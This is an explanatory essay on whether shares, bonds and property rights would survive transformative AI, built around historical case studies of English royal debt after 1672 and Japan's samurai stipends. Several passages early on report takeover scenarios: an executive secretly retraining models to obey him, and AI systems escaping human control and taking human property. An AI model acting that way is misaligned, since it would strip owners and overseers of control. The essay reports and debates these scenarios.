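# Whether financial claims and property rights would survive a transformative AI transition

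## What owners hold and how they can lose it

A financial claim is a right to receive payment from someone else. Common kinds are shares, bonds, fund holdings and pensions. A property right is broader and covers using a thing, earning from it, selling it and keeping others away from it. It lasts only as long as other people or the state enforce it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether either would survive a transition to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that may come to do nearly all human work.

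The disagreement matters in practice because many plans for sharing AI wealth depend on such claims. Some plans give a government stakes in AI companies, others give citizens shares in a fund, and a few companies have promised to limit or give away extremely large profits. All of these pay out only if the claims remain binding once AI has made a state, a firm or the AI systems themselves far more powerful than the people who hold the claims.

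### Four kinds of claim

A share is part ownership of a company. It normally gives its holder a vote on the board's members and a proportional part of any dividend the board chooses to pay. If the company closes, the holder also gets a proportional part of whatever remains after the creditors are paid. A share gives no right to take the company's property, and the board of a profitable company may pay no dividend for decades. A registrar keeps the official list of shareholders, but most American investors are not on it. A central depository holds their shares, brokers have accounts with the depository, and the brokers record what each investor holds.

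A bond is a promise to pay stated sums on stated dates in a stated currency. When a company misses a payment, the bondholder can sue, and a court can order the sale of the company's assets. Holders of government bonds have weaker legal protection, because the government employs the judges and the police and often issues the currency it owes.

A fund holding is a unit in a pool of shares, bonds or other assets. A manager chooses the assets, a custodian (usually a bank) holds them, and the saver has a right to the value of the unit. The manager and the custodian are two more parties in the chain behind each share in the pool. Many pensions work the same way, while others are only a promise from an employer or a state.

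A pledge is a promise to hand something over later, often for nothing in return. English and American courts generally don't enforce a simple promise of a gift, though they may if the promisor signed a formal deed or if somebody reasonably relied on the promise. A pledge's value depends heavily on how it is drafted. A windfall pledge, in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large future profits, can range from a binding contract to a public statement with no legal force.

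Unlike a house, which its owner can live in, a share benefits its owner only through what other people do. The company has to earn a profit and distribute it, and the registrar and the custodian have to keep honest records and release the money. If any of them refuses, a court has to hear the complaint and a state has to enforce the judgment. A stronger party that wants to stop the payment needs to control only one of these institutions. For example, it can order the custodian to freeze an account without interfering with the company, the registrar or the courts.

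Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, describes property rights as entries in government databases, which governments already routinely ignore and which always depend on some level of violence or power. A commenter on his post thought this was too narrow and pointed to the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson, who explain respect for property partly by people's wish to avoid the cost of constant fighting. On either account, an owner's security depends on other people having reasons to leave the property alone.

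### Ways a claim fails

Outright theft is only the most visible way to lose a claim. At least seven things can go wrong, and history or ordinary business supplies an example of each:

- Seizure: in 1938 Mexico took over the property of foreign oil companies.
- Repudiation, in which a debtor declares that it does not owe the debt: in 1918 the Bolshevik government declared the loans of the tsarist state void.
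- Inflation: a German with 10,000 marks in the bank in 1914 still had 10,000 marks in November 1923, when a loaf of bread cost far more.
- Dilution, in which new shares shrink an owner's fraction of a firm: in 2008 the US government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG as a condition of rescuing it, which left the existing shareholders with about a fifth.
- Punitive tax: in the later 1970s Britain's top rate of tax on investment income stood at 98%.
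- Change of regime: Japan's samurai drew hereditary stipends under the old order, and the government that replaced it in 1868 ended those stipends within nine years.
- Survival on paper: a family keeps the title to its house, but hardly anyone wants to buy or rent it any longer.

Inflation, dilution and tax can all happen within the law, so the holder may have nobody to sue. The last item on the list needs no hostile act. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect something like it to happen to ordinary American homes. They point out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that a cheap house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The land under it is worth little by itself, since the price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most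 of a home's value comes from the building, which wears out, and in cities from being near other people, which they expect to matter less once work no longer depends on it. A family whose wealth is mostly in its home could keep a secure title and still become much poorer relative to shareholders.

### Who could gain the power to take

Three parties could become strong enough in an AI transition to ignore the people who hold claims on them. One is a state. Trammell and Patel write that if robots can build more robots, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the argument that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.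 Foreign bondholders and shareholders would have little leverage over such a country. Its own citizens might not have much more if its army no longer needed soldiers.

Owners could also lose what they hold to a firm, or to a small group inside one. Company law lets a board dismiss a chief executive, and the dismissal works because guards, banks and staff all act on it. Lermen asks whether a chief executive who had aligned a vastly capable AI to himself would step down because the board showed him a document saying he must. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered under Lermen's post that getting into that position would be hard. He argued that AI companies train their models on a written specification, so an executive who wanted personal obedience would have to put it in a public document or secretly retrain every important model. To do it secretly, he would have to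 replace the alignment team with people both pliable and extremely competent, and keep the rest of the company and the government from noticing for months. Another commenter replied that this shows only that one person would struggle to cheat the company, and that a whole company might find it much easier to cheat everybody else. That would be nearly as bad for outside shareholders, since the insiders could divide the gains among themselves.

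Finally, AI systems themselves could take owners' property if humans lose control of them. Writers disagree about whether AIs would have their own reasons to leave human property alone. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks they would, because each AI would fear being the next target. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property and still take human property.

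### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

People began to argue openly about the security of property in the last days of 2025, when Trammell and Patel published an essay about inequality. They started from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates across generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel believe this account will probably be right about the future, even though it was wrong about the past.

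The essay argues that the share of income going to owners of capital depends on whether capital needs labor. A hammer is useful only with a worker to swing it. If doubling the number of hammers cuts the income from each by more than half, hammer owners as a group earn less than before, and workers gain because labor is now the scarce input. Economists call such inputs gross complements. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as strong support for the view that capital and labor are gross complements in the US economy, and notes that capital's share of income in the developed world has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. If robots could do every job without workers, adding another robot would barely lower the earnings of the existing ones. Capital would then be a gross substitute for labor, and its owners' share of all income would climb toward 100 percent.

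What people own at the transition then matters a great deal, because nobody can catch up by working. Ownership is already very uneven. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution stand at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public stock at well over 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public stock that American households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality would settle at an extreme level, perhaps 0.95. But some people will save more than others, and large investors can buy into private companies that small ones cannot. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything, eventually including galaxies, will belong to those who were richest at the transition,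 saved the most and invested for the longest term.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied within days. In *Dos Capital* he agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls this basic math. But he objects to premises the essay leaves unstated, namely that humans remain the main owners of capital, that a working government can collect taxes, and that everyone goes on respecting private property indefinitely and at any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and who compares a human title deed in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Scott Alexander had raised a milder doubt before the essay appeared. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he lists reasons why a permanent class of AI capitalists might never arise, including that AI could make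 normal property relations meaningless.

Ben Thompson raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, though he is more optimistic. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain subject to human control and the property law of 2025. An AI that no one controls seems more realistic to him. If abundance does arrive, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably, and he wonders whether owning the robots would matter to people if the robots already met all their material wants.

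Even in a transition that goes fairly well, Mowshowitz expects voters to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes if wealth becomes extremely concentrated and voters still control the state. If voters lose control, whoever has it decides how much existing claims count. Very large holdings look unsafe in both cases. A tax on billionaires could leave an ordinary saver better off, but nothing obvious protects that saver from a ruler who answers to nobody. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post added that the concentration itself could break property rights, because people with no stake in a social order stop upholding it.

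Trammell and Patel say their essay aims to work out what follows from Piketty's model if AI brings about a world of capital-driven growth. They leave many other consequences of AI aside and do not try to show that property would be safe. Their argument depends on a more stable world, in which the rich keep control of what they leave to their heirs ("if AI is used to lock in a more stable world"). They also treat private property as a policy choice. In their view, the main reason to keep it after full automation would be to spread power widely, and otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds equally. They propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, which would take from the largest owners by law. Mowshowitz calls such taxation the "nice" case of not respecting private property.

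By June 2026 Trammell and Patel were discussing the danger to particular companies. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel asked why anyone would invest in the AI developer Anthropic if the government was going to keep taking larger shares of it and diluting other investors. Trammell hoped that no populist proposal would expropriate "some particular company that everyone happens to know about". Patel also worried that a few dominant AI companies make an easy political target. He cited the US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Under this 1950 law, the government can compel firms to put its orders first.

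Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, argued for shares over government payments in the same conversation. He said that people who live on a government check depend on who is in power, while people who own capital "just have a share". He is partly right, because a legislature has to fund the checks every year and can end them by doing nothing, while somebody has to act to take a share away. But having to act only slows a government down. If it has stopped needing its citizens' work, taxes or military service, it can cancel an entry in a share register about as easily as a check, unless something restrains it.

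### Ten tests of the assumption

Past governments have faced that choice many times. Six examples are England's royal debts after 1672; Japan's samurai stipends in the 1870s; the loans that Russia's revolutionaries cancelled and the companies they seized after 1917; Germany's hyperinflation; American gold bonds in 1933, together with Russia's frozen reserves since 2022; and the oil nationalizations from Mexico to Venezuela. In each, a state could refuse to pay, and the holders could not easily force it to. The claims included bonds, stipends and whole companies, and the outcomes ranged from payment to total loss.

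The six cases are better evidence of how confiscation happens and what stops it, but they give no estimate of how often powerful states confiscate, because historians write more about famous defaults than about bonds that paid on time. They also all concern states, so they apply only by analogy to a dominant firm and even more loosely to AI systems. Four AI cases partly fill that gap: proposals for public stakes in AI companies, the argument that AI systems would respect human property, the Windfall Clause (a proposed contract for sharing extreme AI profits) and the cap that OpenAI once placed on its investors' returns.

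The same questions apply to each: who had the power to take what owners held, what restrained them, who got paid, how much, and how late. The delay is easy to overlook. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment that arrives ten years late is worth about 61% of its face value. At 30%, a rate Patel mentions for investment in a fast-growing AI economy, it is worth about 7%.

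## Why a powerful government pays its debts: England after 1672

In January 1672 Charles II of England stopped paying the London bankers who had lent to him. They were goldsmiths who took deposits from the public and lent them to the Crown in return for treasury orders, which entitled the bankers to payment out of tax revenue as it came in. Charles needed to fit out about sixty ships for a war against the Dutch, and the bankers would lend no more, so he kept the tax money. Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History* puts the stopped debt at slightly over £1 million, about a year's tax revenue. Historians call the episode the Stop of the Exchequer, after the office that received and paid out the Crown's money.

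The *Calendar of Treasury Books*, an edition of the Treasury's records on British History Online, rejects a later story that Charles seized cash the bankers had left in the Exchequer for safekeeping. The same records show that the Exchequer kept repaying some private lenders in the half-year after the stop, including John Sherland, who had lent in July 1670 and got £111 6s. 8d. Charles did not deny that he owed the bankers. When he extended the stop to the following May, in a declaration that the online archive Distant Reader reproduces, he wrote that his subjects need not fear being "in the least defrauded of any thing that is justly due to them".

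The bankers waited 34 years for a settlement. Charles replaced their orders with long-term claims, but much of the interest on these was still unpaid when his family lost the throne in 1688. In 1706 the government added the debt to the national debt at half the original principal and began to pay 3% interest. Moshe Milevsky, a finance professor who follows the debt to its end in *Diary of a Default*, calculated that holders earned 0.01% a year over the whole period, according to Tax Research UK's *Money from 1672 to 1694* (2021). In total, they got back roughly what they had lent.

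Charles and his bankers had what economists would call a commitment problem. A king who needs a loan gains by promising to repay it, but once he has the money he gains by keeping it. Lenders know this in advance, so a king who is free to default either can't borrow or must pay enough interest to cover the risk. According to North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), on the eve of the 1688 revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6% to 30%. Holland was borrowing £5 million long-term at 4%. To borrow on Dutch terms, an English king needed a credible commitment, a promise he would still have reason to keep when payment fell due.

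### Parliament and the Bank of England

Charles's brother James II succeeded him and lost the throne in 1688 to James's daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. Parliament offered them the crown and, in the settlement that followed, increased its control over public finances. The Crown could raise no new tax without Parliament's consent, and Parliament soon began to audit government spending. William took England into a war with France that lasted until 1697 and cost far more than the Crown's ordinary revenue.

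Parliament paid for much of the war by borrowing, and it began attaching a new tax to each long-term loan so that the king could not decide each year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 it offered to let the subscribers to a £1.2 million loan incorporate as the Bank of England. Investors took a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within a fortnight.

The Bank of England managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. It also depended on the government's interest payments. If those stopped, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government could no longer borrow through it. In 1698 Parliament added a separate fund to cover loans when the taxes assigned to repay them had raised too little.

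The table pairs the size of the debt with the interest rate on a long-term loan from about the same time, using figures that North and Weingast collected.

| Period | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1707–10 | £21.4 million | 6.25% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

In 1688 the government's debt was about £1 million, or 2 to 3% of a year's national output. By 1720 it was roughly equal to a year's output, and by 1750 it was £78 million. Consumer prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688, so the government was not using inflation to reduce the real value of its debt either.

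### North and Weingast's explanation

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this history the best-known example of a government binding itself. In their account, a ruler can win lenders' trust by building a record of repayment or by accepting rules he cannot break. They think trust based on the record alone rarely lasts. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the first year's interest but then refused to repay the principal, which the lenders got back only in 1628. A king who expects to need more loans has a reason to repay, but if a war could take his throne, he cares much more about cash today than about the interest rate he will face in ten years.

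They also give examples of kings who confiscated their lenders' wealth after finding other lenders. Edward I of England did this to the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did it to the Templars in similar circumstances.

Before 1688, on this account, a king could change the terms of a loan by himself, because he could issue his own ordinances and dismiss judges who ruled against him. Afterwards he needed Parliament's consent. Parliament represented wealthy people, who would agree to a default only if they expected to gain from it. William had good reasons to accept this limit. Parliament voted him enough tax to fight France, which took away the usual motive for default, and the English had already removed two kings in forty years.

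Parliament did not start robbing lenders itself. North and Weingast argue that no single body could have done so. Parliament could grant money only for purposes the Crown had proposed, and the courts were independent of both Parliament and the Crown. The central administration that had enforced the early Stuarts' seizures had been gone since 1641, and many interests would have fought any attempt to rebuild it. North and Weingast infer from the debt figures that lenders thought the risk had fallen, because the interest rate fell even as the government sought many times more money.

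### What the critics found

Interest rates fell more slowly than this account suggests. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch ones, so some of the eventual fall probably had causes outside English politics. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

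If investors had feared for their property under the Stuarts, they should have demanded higher returns before 1688 than after. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sudden fall in private returns after 1688, and concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600. In *Institutions*, a draft chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, he adds that government spending averaged 2.2% of national income from 1600 to 1688 and then quickly rose above 10%, which made the new regime much more expensive for ordinary taxpayers.

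Clark's evidence seriously weakens the claim that 1688 made private property safe. It weakens the claim about public debt less, since a king can leave his subjects' farms alone and still default on his loans. The tax figures could also explain the lenders' confidence, because a government that collects several times as much revenue is better able to pay. But Parliament voted those taxes after it gained control over spending, so the effect of higher revenue is hard to separate from the effect of parliamentary control.

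Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but say it created very few new legal rules. Parliament had audited royal spending before, and it had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 called only for frequent parliaments, and a medieval statute had already promised annual ones. But practice changed, because from 1689 Parliament met every year and could enforce laws that earlier kings had evaded. On this view, the balance of power behind the rules protected lenders, and the same rules had protected them poorly when that balance was different.

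*Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) identifies another gap in the argument. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and a default would have cut their taxes because a land tax helped to service the debt. Only 10 to 15% of the House of Commons came from the London financial world. Stasavage attributes the repayment to a bargain within the Whig party. Whig landowners voted to pay the lenders, and in return the lenders' representatives supported them on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Between 1694 and 1715, thirty of the Bank's directors were Whigs and three were Tories.

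The rival Tory party took over the government in 1710 and won a landslide in the Commons that October. Bank stock fell by 20% between July and early November. The government's borrowing costs rose, and in 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares of the new South Sea Company without giving the creditors a choice. Rates dropped again after the Whigs won both houses in 1715, though Parliament had the same powers throughout. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) dates the consolidation of Britain's credit to the long period of Whig rule that began in 1715.

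In France in 1715, the duc de Saint-Simon urged the regent to summon the Estates General, the national assembly, because he expected it to choose default. Its members would come mostly from the provinces, while the Crown's creditors were financiers in Paris, so a stronger parliament would have made those creditors less safe. The regent did not summon the assembly and defaulted on his own authority.

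Stasavage also points out that a veto protects lenders only against a decision to cheat them. When revenue falls short, a single chamber can cause a default by refusing to raise taxes or cut spending. The Bank helped protect lenders because more and more of the government's money passed through it, and it could withhold that money if they went unpaid. Removing this power would have required a new law, so lenders were fairly safe as long as their allies controlled one chamber.

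The best evidence for North and Weingast comes from the debt that Charles stopped paying. *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019) tracks its yield, which falls when buyers are willing to pay more for the debt. Holders had received no interest for years, but when Parliament authorized new payments, buyers trusted its promise more than they had trusted Charles even while he was paying. The yield fell below its level from the years when Charles paid, and it soon approached the return on other investments.

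Even so, Parliament gave those holders only half their principal, while the people who lent to the new regime kept their full claims. In 1711 the navy's creditors also found that a powerful Parliament did not have to treat all lenders alike. North and Weingast's general argument about secure property is doubtful, and they overstate how quickly the constitution worked. A narrower conclusion holds. The English state could borrow on a new scale once people allied with its lenders could block a default, though lenders without such allies did worse under the same constitution.

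### Other reasons for the strong to pay

Some economists think rulers' wish to borrow again can be enough to make them repay. In a 1981 model, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz assumed that lenders permanently cut off any country that defaults. A country with an unsteady income wants to borrow in bad years, so it repays as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it could keep by defaulting. Lenders know this, so they lend no more than it would choose to repay.

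Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff objected in 1989 that the threat of losing future loans may not deter default. Suppose a government defaults and uses the payments it would have sent to its lenders to buy insurance from someone else, paying cash in advance. The insurer pays out in bad years, when the government would have wanted loans, and the government is richer by the debt it did not repay. Losing access to loans then does it no harm, and lenders who foresee this will not lend on reputation alone. This works only if somebody will sell the defaulter insurance and honor the contract, and a king at war with his richest neighbors might not find anyone. Still, the objection shows that lenders usually need some penalty besides refusing the next loan.

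Mancur Olson argued that rulers hold back from seizing property because they want future taxes, and he compared them to bandits. A bandit passing through a village takes everything he can carry, but one who settles there and expects to stay takes a regular share and keeps other bandits out, because villagers plant more when they can keep part of the harvest. This gives owners some security without a parliament, but only while the ruler expects to stay in power. Olson noted that a king who expects to lose power soon gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he could still collect from it.

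In a 1997 article, Weingast asked when subjects can punish a ruler who takes from some of them. If the ruler robs one group and shares the proceeds with another, the second group may keep him in power. He is restrained only if both groups would turn against him for robbing either one. Charles's default fits the first case fairly well, because he kept repaying small private lenders who might otherwise have sided with the bankers. The later debt, by contrast, gave thousands of holders a common reason to defend the regime. Weber, a historian at St Andrews, found that eighteenth-century writers accused William III of introducing public borrowing for that purpose.

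Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer found a narrower kind of protection in Mexico between 1876 and 1929. The government was unstable or dictatorial for most of that period, but many large investors kept their property. They argue that the government protected selected owners and let powerful politicians share in their profits. Those politicians would have lost money from a seizure and were strong enough to resist one. The arrangement didn't protect owners who had no such partners.

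All these explanations depend on what happens to a ruler after he breaks a promise, and Daron Acemoglu explained in 2003 why they have to. No court can hold a ruler to a deal in which owners pay him to leave their property alone, even though such a deal could in principle make both sides better off. He could accept the payment and then take the property anyway, and if he gave up his power first to rule that out, the owners could stop paying him.

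### When paying is worth more than taking

A simple calculation combines these reasons. Suppose a ruler can seize property worth T today. If he does, he loses a benefit worth B, such as cheaper loans or higher tax revenue, in every later year. Let d be the value he puts today on one pound of benefit next year. If d is 0.95, he values next year's pound at 95 pence. The value of d is lower if he is impatient or fears losing power.

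If he leaves the property alone, he receives B next year, worth dB today, then B again the year after, worth d²B, and so on. The sum dB + d²B + d³B + … equals dB/(1 − d). He therefore does best to pay if

T ≤ dB/(1 − d).

With T = 100, B = 8 and d = 0.95, the right side is 152, which is more than T, so the ruler pays. If the annual benefit B falls to 3, the right side is 57 and he takes the property. He switches when B is about 5.3. A war can also make him default without any change in B. If the danger of defeat lowers d from 0.95 to 0.9 while B is still 8, the right side drops from 152 to 72, which is less than T.

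Olson's theory is mainly about d, and Eaton and Gersovitz's is about B. Bulow and Rogoff object that B may be close to zero. For a foreign investor, B can fall once the investment is built, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. AI could lower B for everyone if governments came to need their people's work and money less.

The formula leaves out immediate punishments, such as a revolt or the loss of an ally. If seizing the property also causes the ruler an immediate loss of C, he pays when T ≤ C + dB/(1 − d). With B = 3, an immediate loss of 43 would be just enough to protect the property. The formula also assumes that the victims never forgive. If lenders come back after ten years, the ruler with B = 8 and d = 0.95 gives up benefits worth only 61, so he takes the 100.

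Governments can also take only part of a claim, as Parliament did when it halved the bankers' principal, and a partial taking may provoke a much smaller reaction than a total one. The formula also gives one value of T for the whole state, but people within a government have different interests. A member of Parliament who owned government bonds would have lost money in a default, while a landowner who owned none might have paid less tax. The outcome in England depended on which of these groups had more votes.

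Finally, the formula treats B as constant. Suppose instead that the ruler knows B will fall from 8 to 3 in some future year. Before then, if he waits a year and then takes the property, he gets 8 plus 100, which is worth 102.6 to him today, compared with 100 for taking it now, so he keeps paying. Once B falls, waiting another year is worth only 97.85, and he takes the property at once. Until then his record of payment would be perfect, and the owners could not tell from it what he meant to do next. If they saw the change coming, they might try to move their wealth out of his reach, which would give him a reason to act sooner.

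## Japan's samurai stipends, 1871–1876

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors and, until 1868, its ruling class. Harootunian (1960), in *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period*, counts about 1.8 million of them in 400,000 families, or 5 to 6% of the population. In the late sixteenth century their lords, the daimyo, moved them off the land and into towns, taxed the villages directly and paid the samurai in rice. When the civil wars ended in the early 1600s, the lords turned their armies into a civil service but kept the military ranks. Samurai families drew stipends generation after generation, in amounts that depended largely on rank. A stipend was therefore a claim on a lord's taxes with no end date, and because it was paid in rice, it protected the family against a rise in the price of rice.

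In January 1868 samurai from the south-western domains of Satsuma and Chōshū seized power from the shogun, the military ruler to whom all the lords owed obedience, and set up a new government under the Emperor Meiji. Most of its leaders were low-ranking samurai, so they came from the class whose stipends they later ended. Of the six historical cases, this one most resembles a future in which people live on shares while AI systems do the work, because the state stopped needing the service that had justified the samurai's income.

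The stipends had already shrunk a good deal by 1871. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* reports that the shogun's defeated retainers had lost about 82% of their income by January 1870. Across the country, samurai below the rank of lord had lost 44%. The lords did much better, because the government let each of them keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income, and many had been spending less than that on their households.

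The lords had also given up the legal basis of their position. In 1869 four of them offered their domains to the emperor in a memorial, translated in *Documents Relative to the Passing of the Old Regime, 1869-1870*. They wrote that the imperial government had "the sole power to give and to take" and that nobody could privately own a foot of land.

### From rice to bonds

In August 1871 the government abolished the domains and replaced the lords with its own governors. Expecting resistance, it had first brought the troops of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa under imperial command (Yamada 2021, *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*). No lord resisted. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and many lords were glad to be rid of the debts. The lords kept their private assets and received pensions and a place in a new peerage.

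The central treasury now had to pay every stipend in the country. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang) puts these payments at between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. *On the Seven Per Cent Sterling Foreign Loan floated in 1873* (Senda, 1984) finds that most finance officials already wanted to abolish the stipends by issuing pension bonds. Early in 1872 the Ministry of Finance proposed to cut the samurai's stipends by a third and exchange the rest for securities worth six years' income. Yoshida Kiyonari, the vice-minister who went abroad to borrow the money, thought the samurai deserved no compensation. Saigō Takamori, a leader from Satsuma, supported the plan enthusiastically. But two senior ministers travelling in America, Iwakura Tomomi and Kido Takayoshi, found it too harsh, and the government dropped it.

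A conscription law followed in January 1873, which opened the army to commoners and ended the samurai's monopoly on military service. That December the government began to tax stipends, at rates from 0.2% for the smallest to 35% for the largest, and assigned the proceeds to the army that replaced the samurai.

At the same time, the government offered a voluntary exchange to anyone with a stipend of less than 100 koku a year (a koku is about five bushels of rice). Those who gave up a hereditary stipend received six years' income, half in cash and half in 8% bonds. The government extended the offer to larger holders in November 1874, and 94,656 samurai accepted, according to Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. Nakamura reports that many spent the money on daily living and were soon destitute, so the government ended the scheme in July 1875.

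Some samurai did not think they had a right to their stipends. Abei Iwane, a samurai from a defeated domain, wanted to give up his stipend of 16 koku, but the governor of Fukushima kept obstructing him. In 1874 Abei complained in writing that stipends were unearned income and unfair to the other classes. Sakeda and Akita call him unusual and estimate that only 10 to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to surrender their stipends.

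In September 1875 the treasury stopped paying stipends in rice and fixed each one as a sum of money, based on rice prices from 1872 to 1874, so holders lost their protection against inflation. On 5 August 1876 the government made the exchange of stipends for bonds compulsory. It argued that the tie between lord and retainer had ended in 1867, along with any reason for paying the stipends.

### The terms of 1876

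Each holder received a bond worth a set number of years' income, and the bond paid a fixed rate of interest. Multiplying the number of years by the interest rate gives the fraction of the old income that remained. This was 5 × 5%, or 25%, for the largest stipends and 14 × 7%, or 98%, for the smallest. The table applies the official scale, as Basco and Tang reproduce it, to five invented holders of hereditary stipends. People whose stipends ended at death received half as many years' income.

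| Old yearly stipend | Years of income | Bond | Interest rate | New yearly income | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥100,000 | 5 | ¥500,000 | 5% | ¥25,000 | 75% |
| ¥5,500 | 7 | ¥38,500 | 5% | ¥1,925 | 65% |
| ¥550 | 8.75 | ¥4,812.50 | 6% | ¥288.75 | 47.5% |
| ¥120 | 11 | ¥1,320 | 6% | ¥79.20 | 34% |
| ¥20 | 14 | ¥280 | 7% | ¥19.60 | 2% |

These cuts are measured against the stipend before tax. The large holders had been paying the 1873 tax, so their after-tax income fell by less. Nakamura calculates that holders in the top band kept 34 to 44% of their after-tax stipend, and those in the lowest band kept 88 to 98%.

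Stipends were perpetual, while the government would repay the bonds within thirty years. That difference hardly matters for the small holder, who received a ¥280 bond in place of an income of ¥20 a year, worth ¥286 when discounted at 7%. At the same rate, the lord's ¥100,000 a year is worth ¥1.43 million, and his bond is worth about ¥376,000 if the government repaid it after thirty years. He lost roughly three-quarters of his claim on either measure.

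The small holders struggled because they had so little to begin with. About 262,000 of the 313,517 recipients received bonds paying 7% interest. Their average bond of ¥415 paid ¥29 a year, while a poor family needed ¥100 to ¥120. The interest came to 8 sen a day (a sen is a hundredth of a yen), compared with the 24 sen a construction laborer earned.

The government's yearly bill fell by 35%, from ¥17.6 million in stipends to ¥11.5 million in interest. The samurai's loss was much greater when measured from before the revolution. Nakamura finds that the class as a whole kept about 42% of its old income, or 35% at 1878 prices, even counting the proceeds of the voluntary exchange. He considers this close to cancellation without compensation. That description is too strong for 1876, when most holders kept nearly all of a small income, but it fits the shogun's retainers, who had lost their incomes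 years earlier.

### Rebellion, inflation and banking

Four major revolts broke out within a year of the compulsory exchange. Saigō, who had left the government in 1873 after losing a dispute over whether to invade Korea, led the last and largest of them. More than 30,000 former samurai joined his army in Satsuma in 1877, and the government's conscript army took eight months to defeat them. The great majority of samurai did not rebel, and those who did had grievances besides money, including the government's March 1876 ban on carrying swords.

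Inflation after the war pushed down the price of the bonds, which many holders had only just received because the government did not deliver them until 1878. Basco and Tang think the inflation may also have encouraged samurai to sell at a discount by making them doubt that the state would pay. By 1882–83, samurai still owned only 17.8% of the bonds in a sample covering 31% of the issue, and many of those were security for loans.

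The state finished redeeming the 7% bonds in 1891, the 6% bonds in 1893 and the 5% bonds in 1906. By then much of the money went to people who had bought the bonds cheaply from samurai in need.

The former lords could afford to wait. The 519 people who received 5% bonds, most of them lords, got 18% of the whole issue, an average of ¥60,527 each. A revision of the banking law in August 1876 gave them a profitable use for these bonds. A national bank could deposit government bonds with the treasury, issue the same amount in banknotes and lend the notes out, so it earned interest on both the bonds and the loans. In 1877 the nobility pooled their bonds in the Fifteenth National Bank, which lent ¥15 million to the Ministry of Finance and paid dividends of 10 to 12%. The nobles had exchanged bonds with a face value of ¥29.1 million for ¥17.8 million of bank capital, so the dividends came to about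 6 to 7% of the bonds' face value, compared with 5% from holding them directly.

Fewer than 10% of ordinary samurai ever held bank shares, and only 12% of the value of their stipend bonds went into bank capital, although historians once believed that the samurai in general had become bankers. Basco and Tang report that samurai and nobles together supplied 76% of the national banks' capital in 1879, but Nakamura shows that the nobles' single bank accounts for most of the stipend bonds behind these banks.

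Accounts differ on how many former samurai became poor. Nakamura writes that almost all fell into need and that few found work as officials, teachers, soldiers or policemen. Yamada cites one estimate that the state employed about 30% of former samurai, and another that more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from government work or business. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a family that was destitute in 1880 could include a schoolteacher by 1890. Even on the more optimistic estimate, nearly half the households did not replace the stipend.

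### Unneeded or bought off

On one reading, the samurai lost their income because the state no longer needed their service or feared their arms. The order of events supports this. The government gathered troops before it abolished the domains, introduced conscription before it taxed the stipends, and banned swords five months before it made the exchange compulsory. In terms of the calculation for England, the yearly benefit of paying the samurai had fallen while the cost remained. The retainers of the defeated shogun, who could not bargain, were the first to lose income and lost the most.

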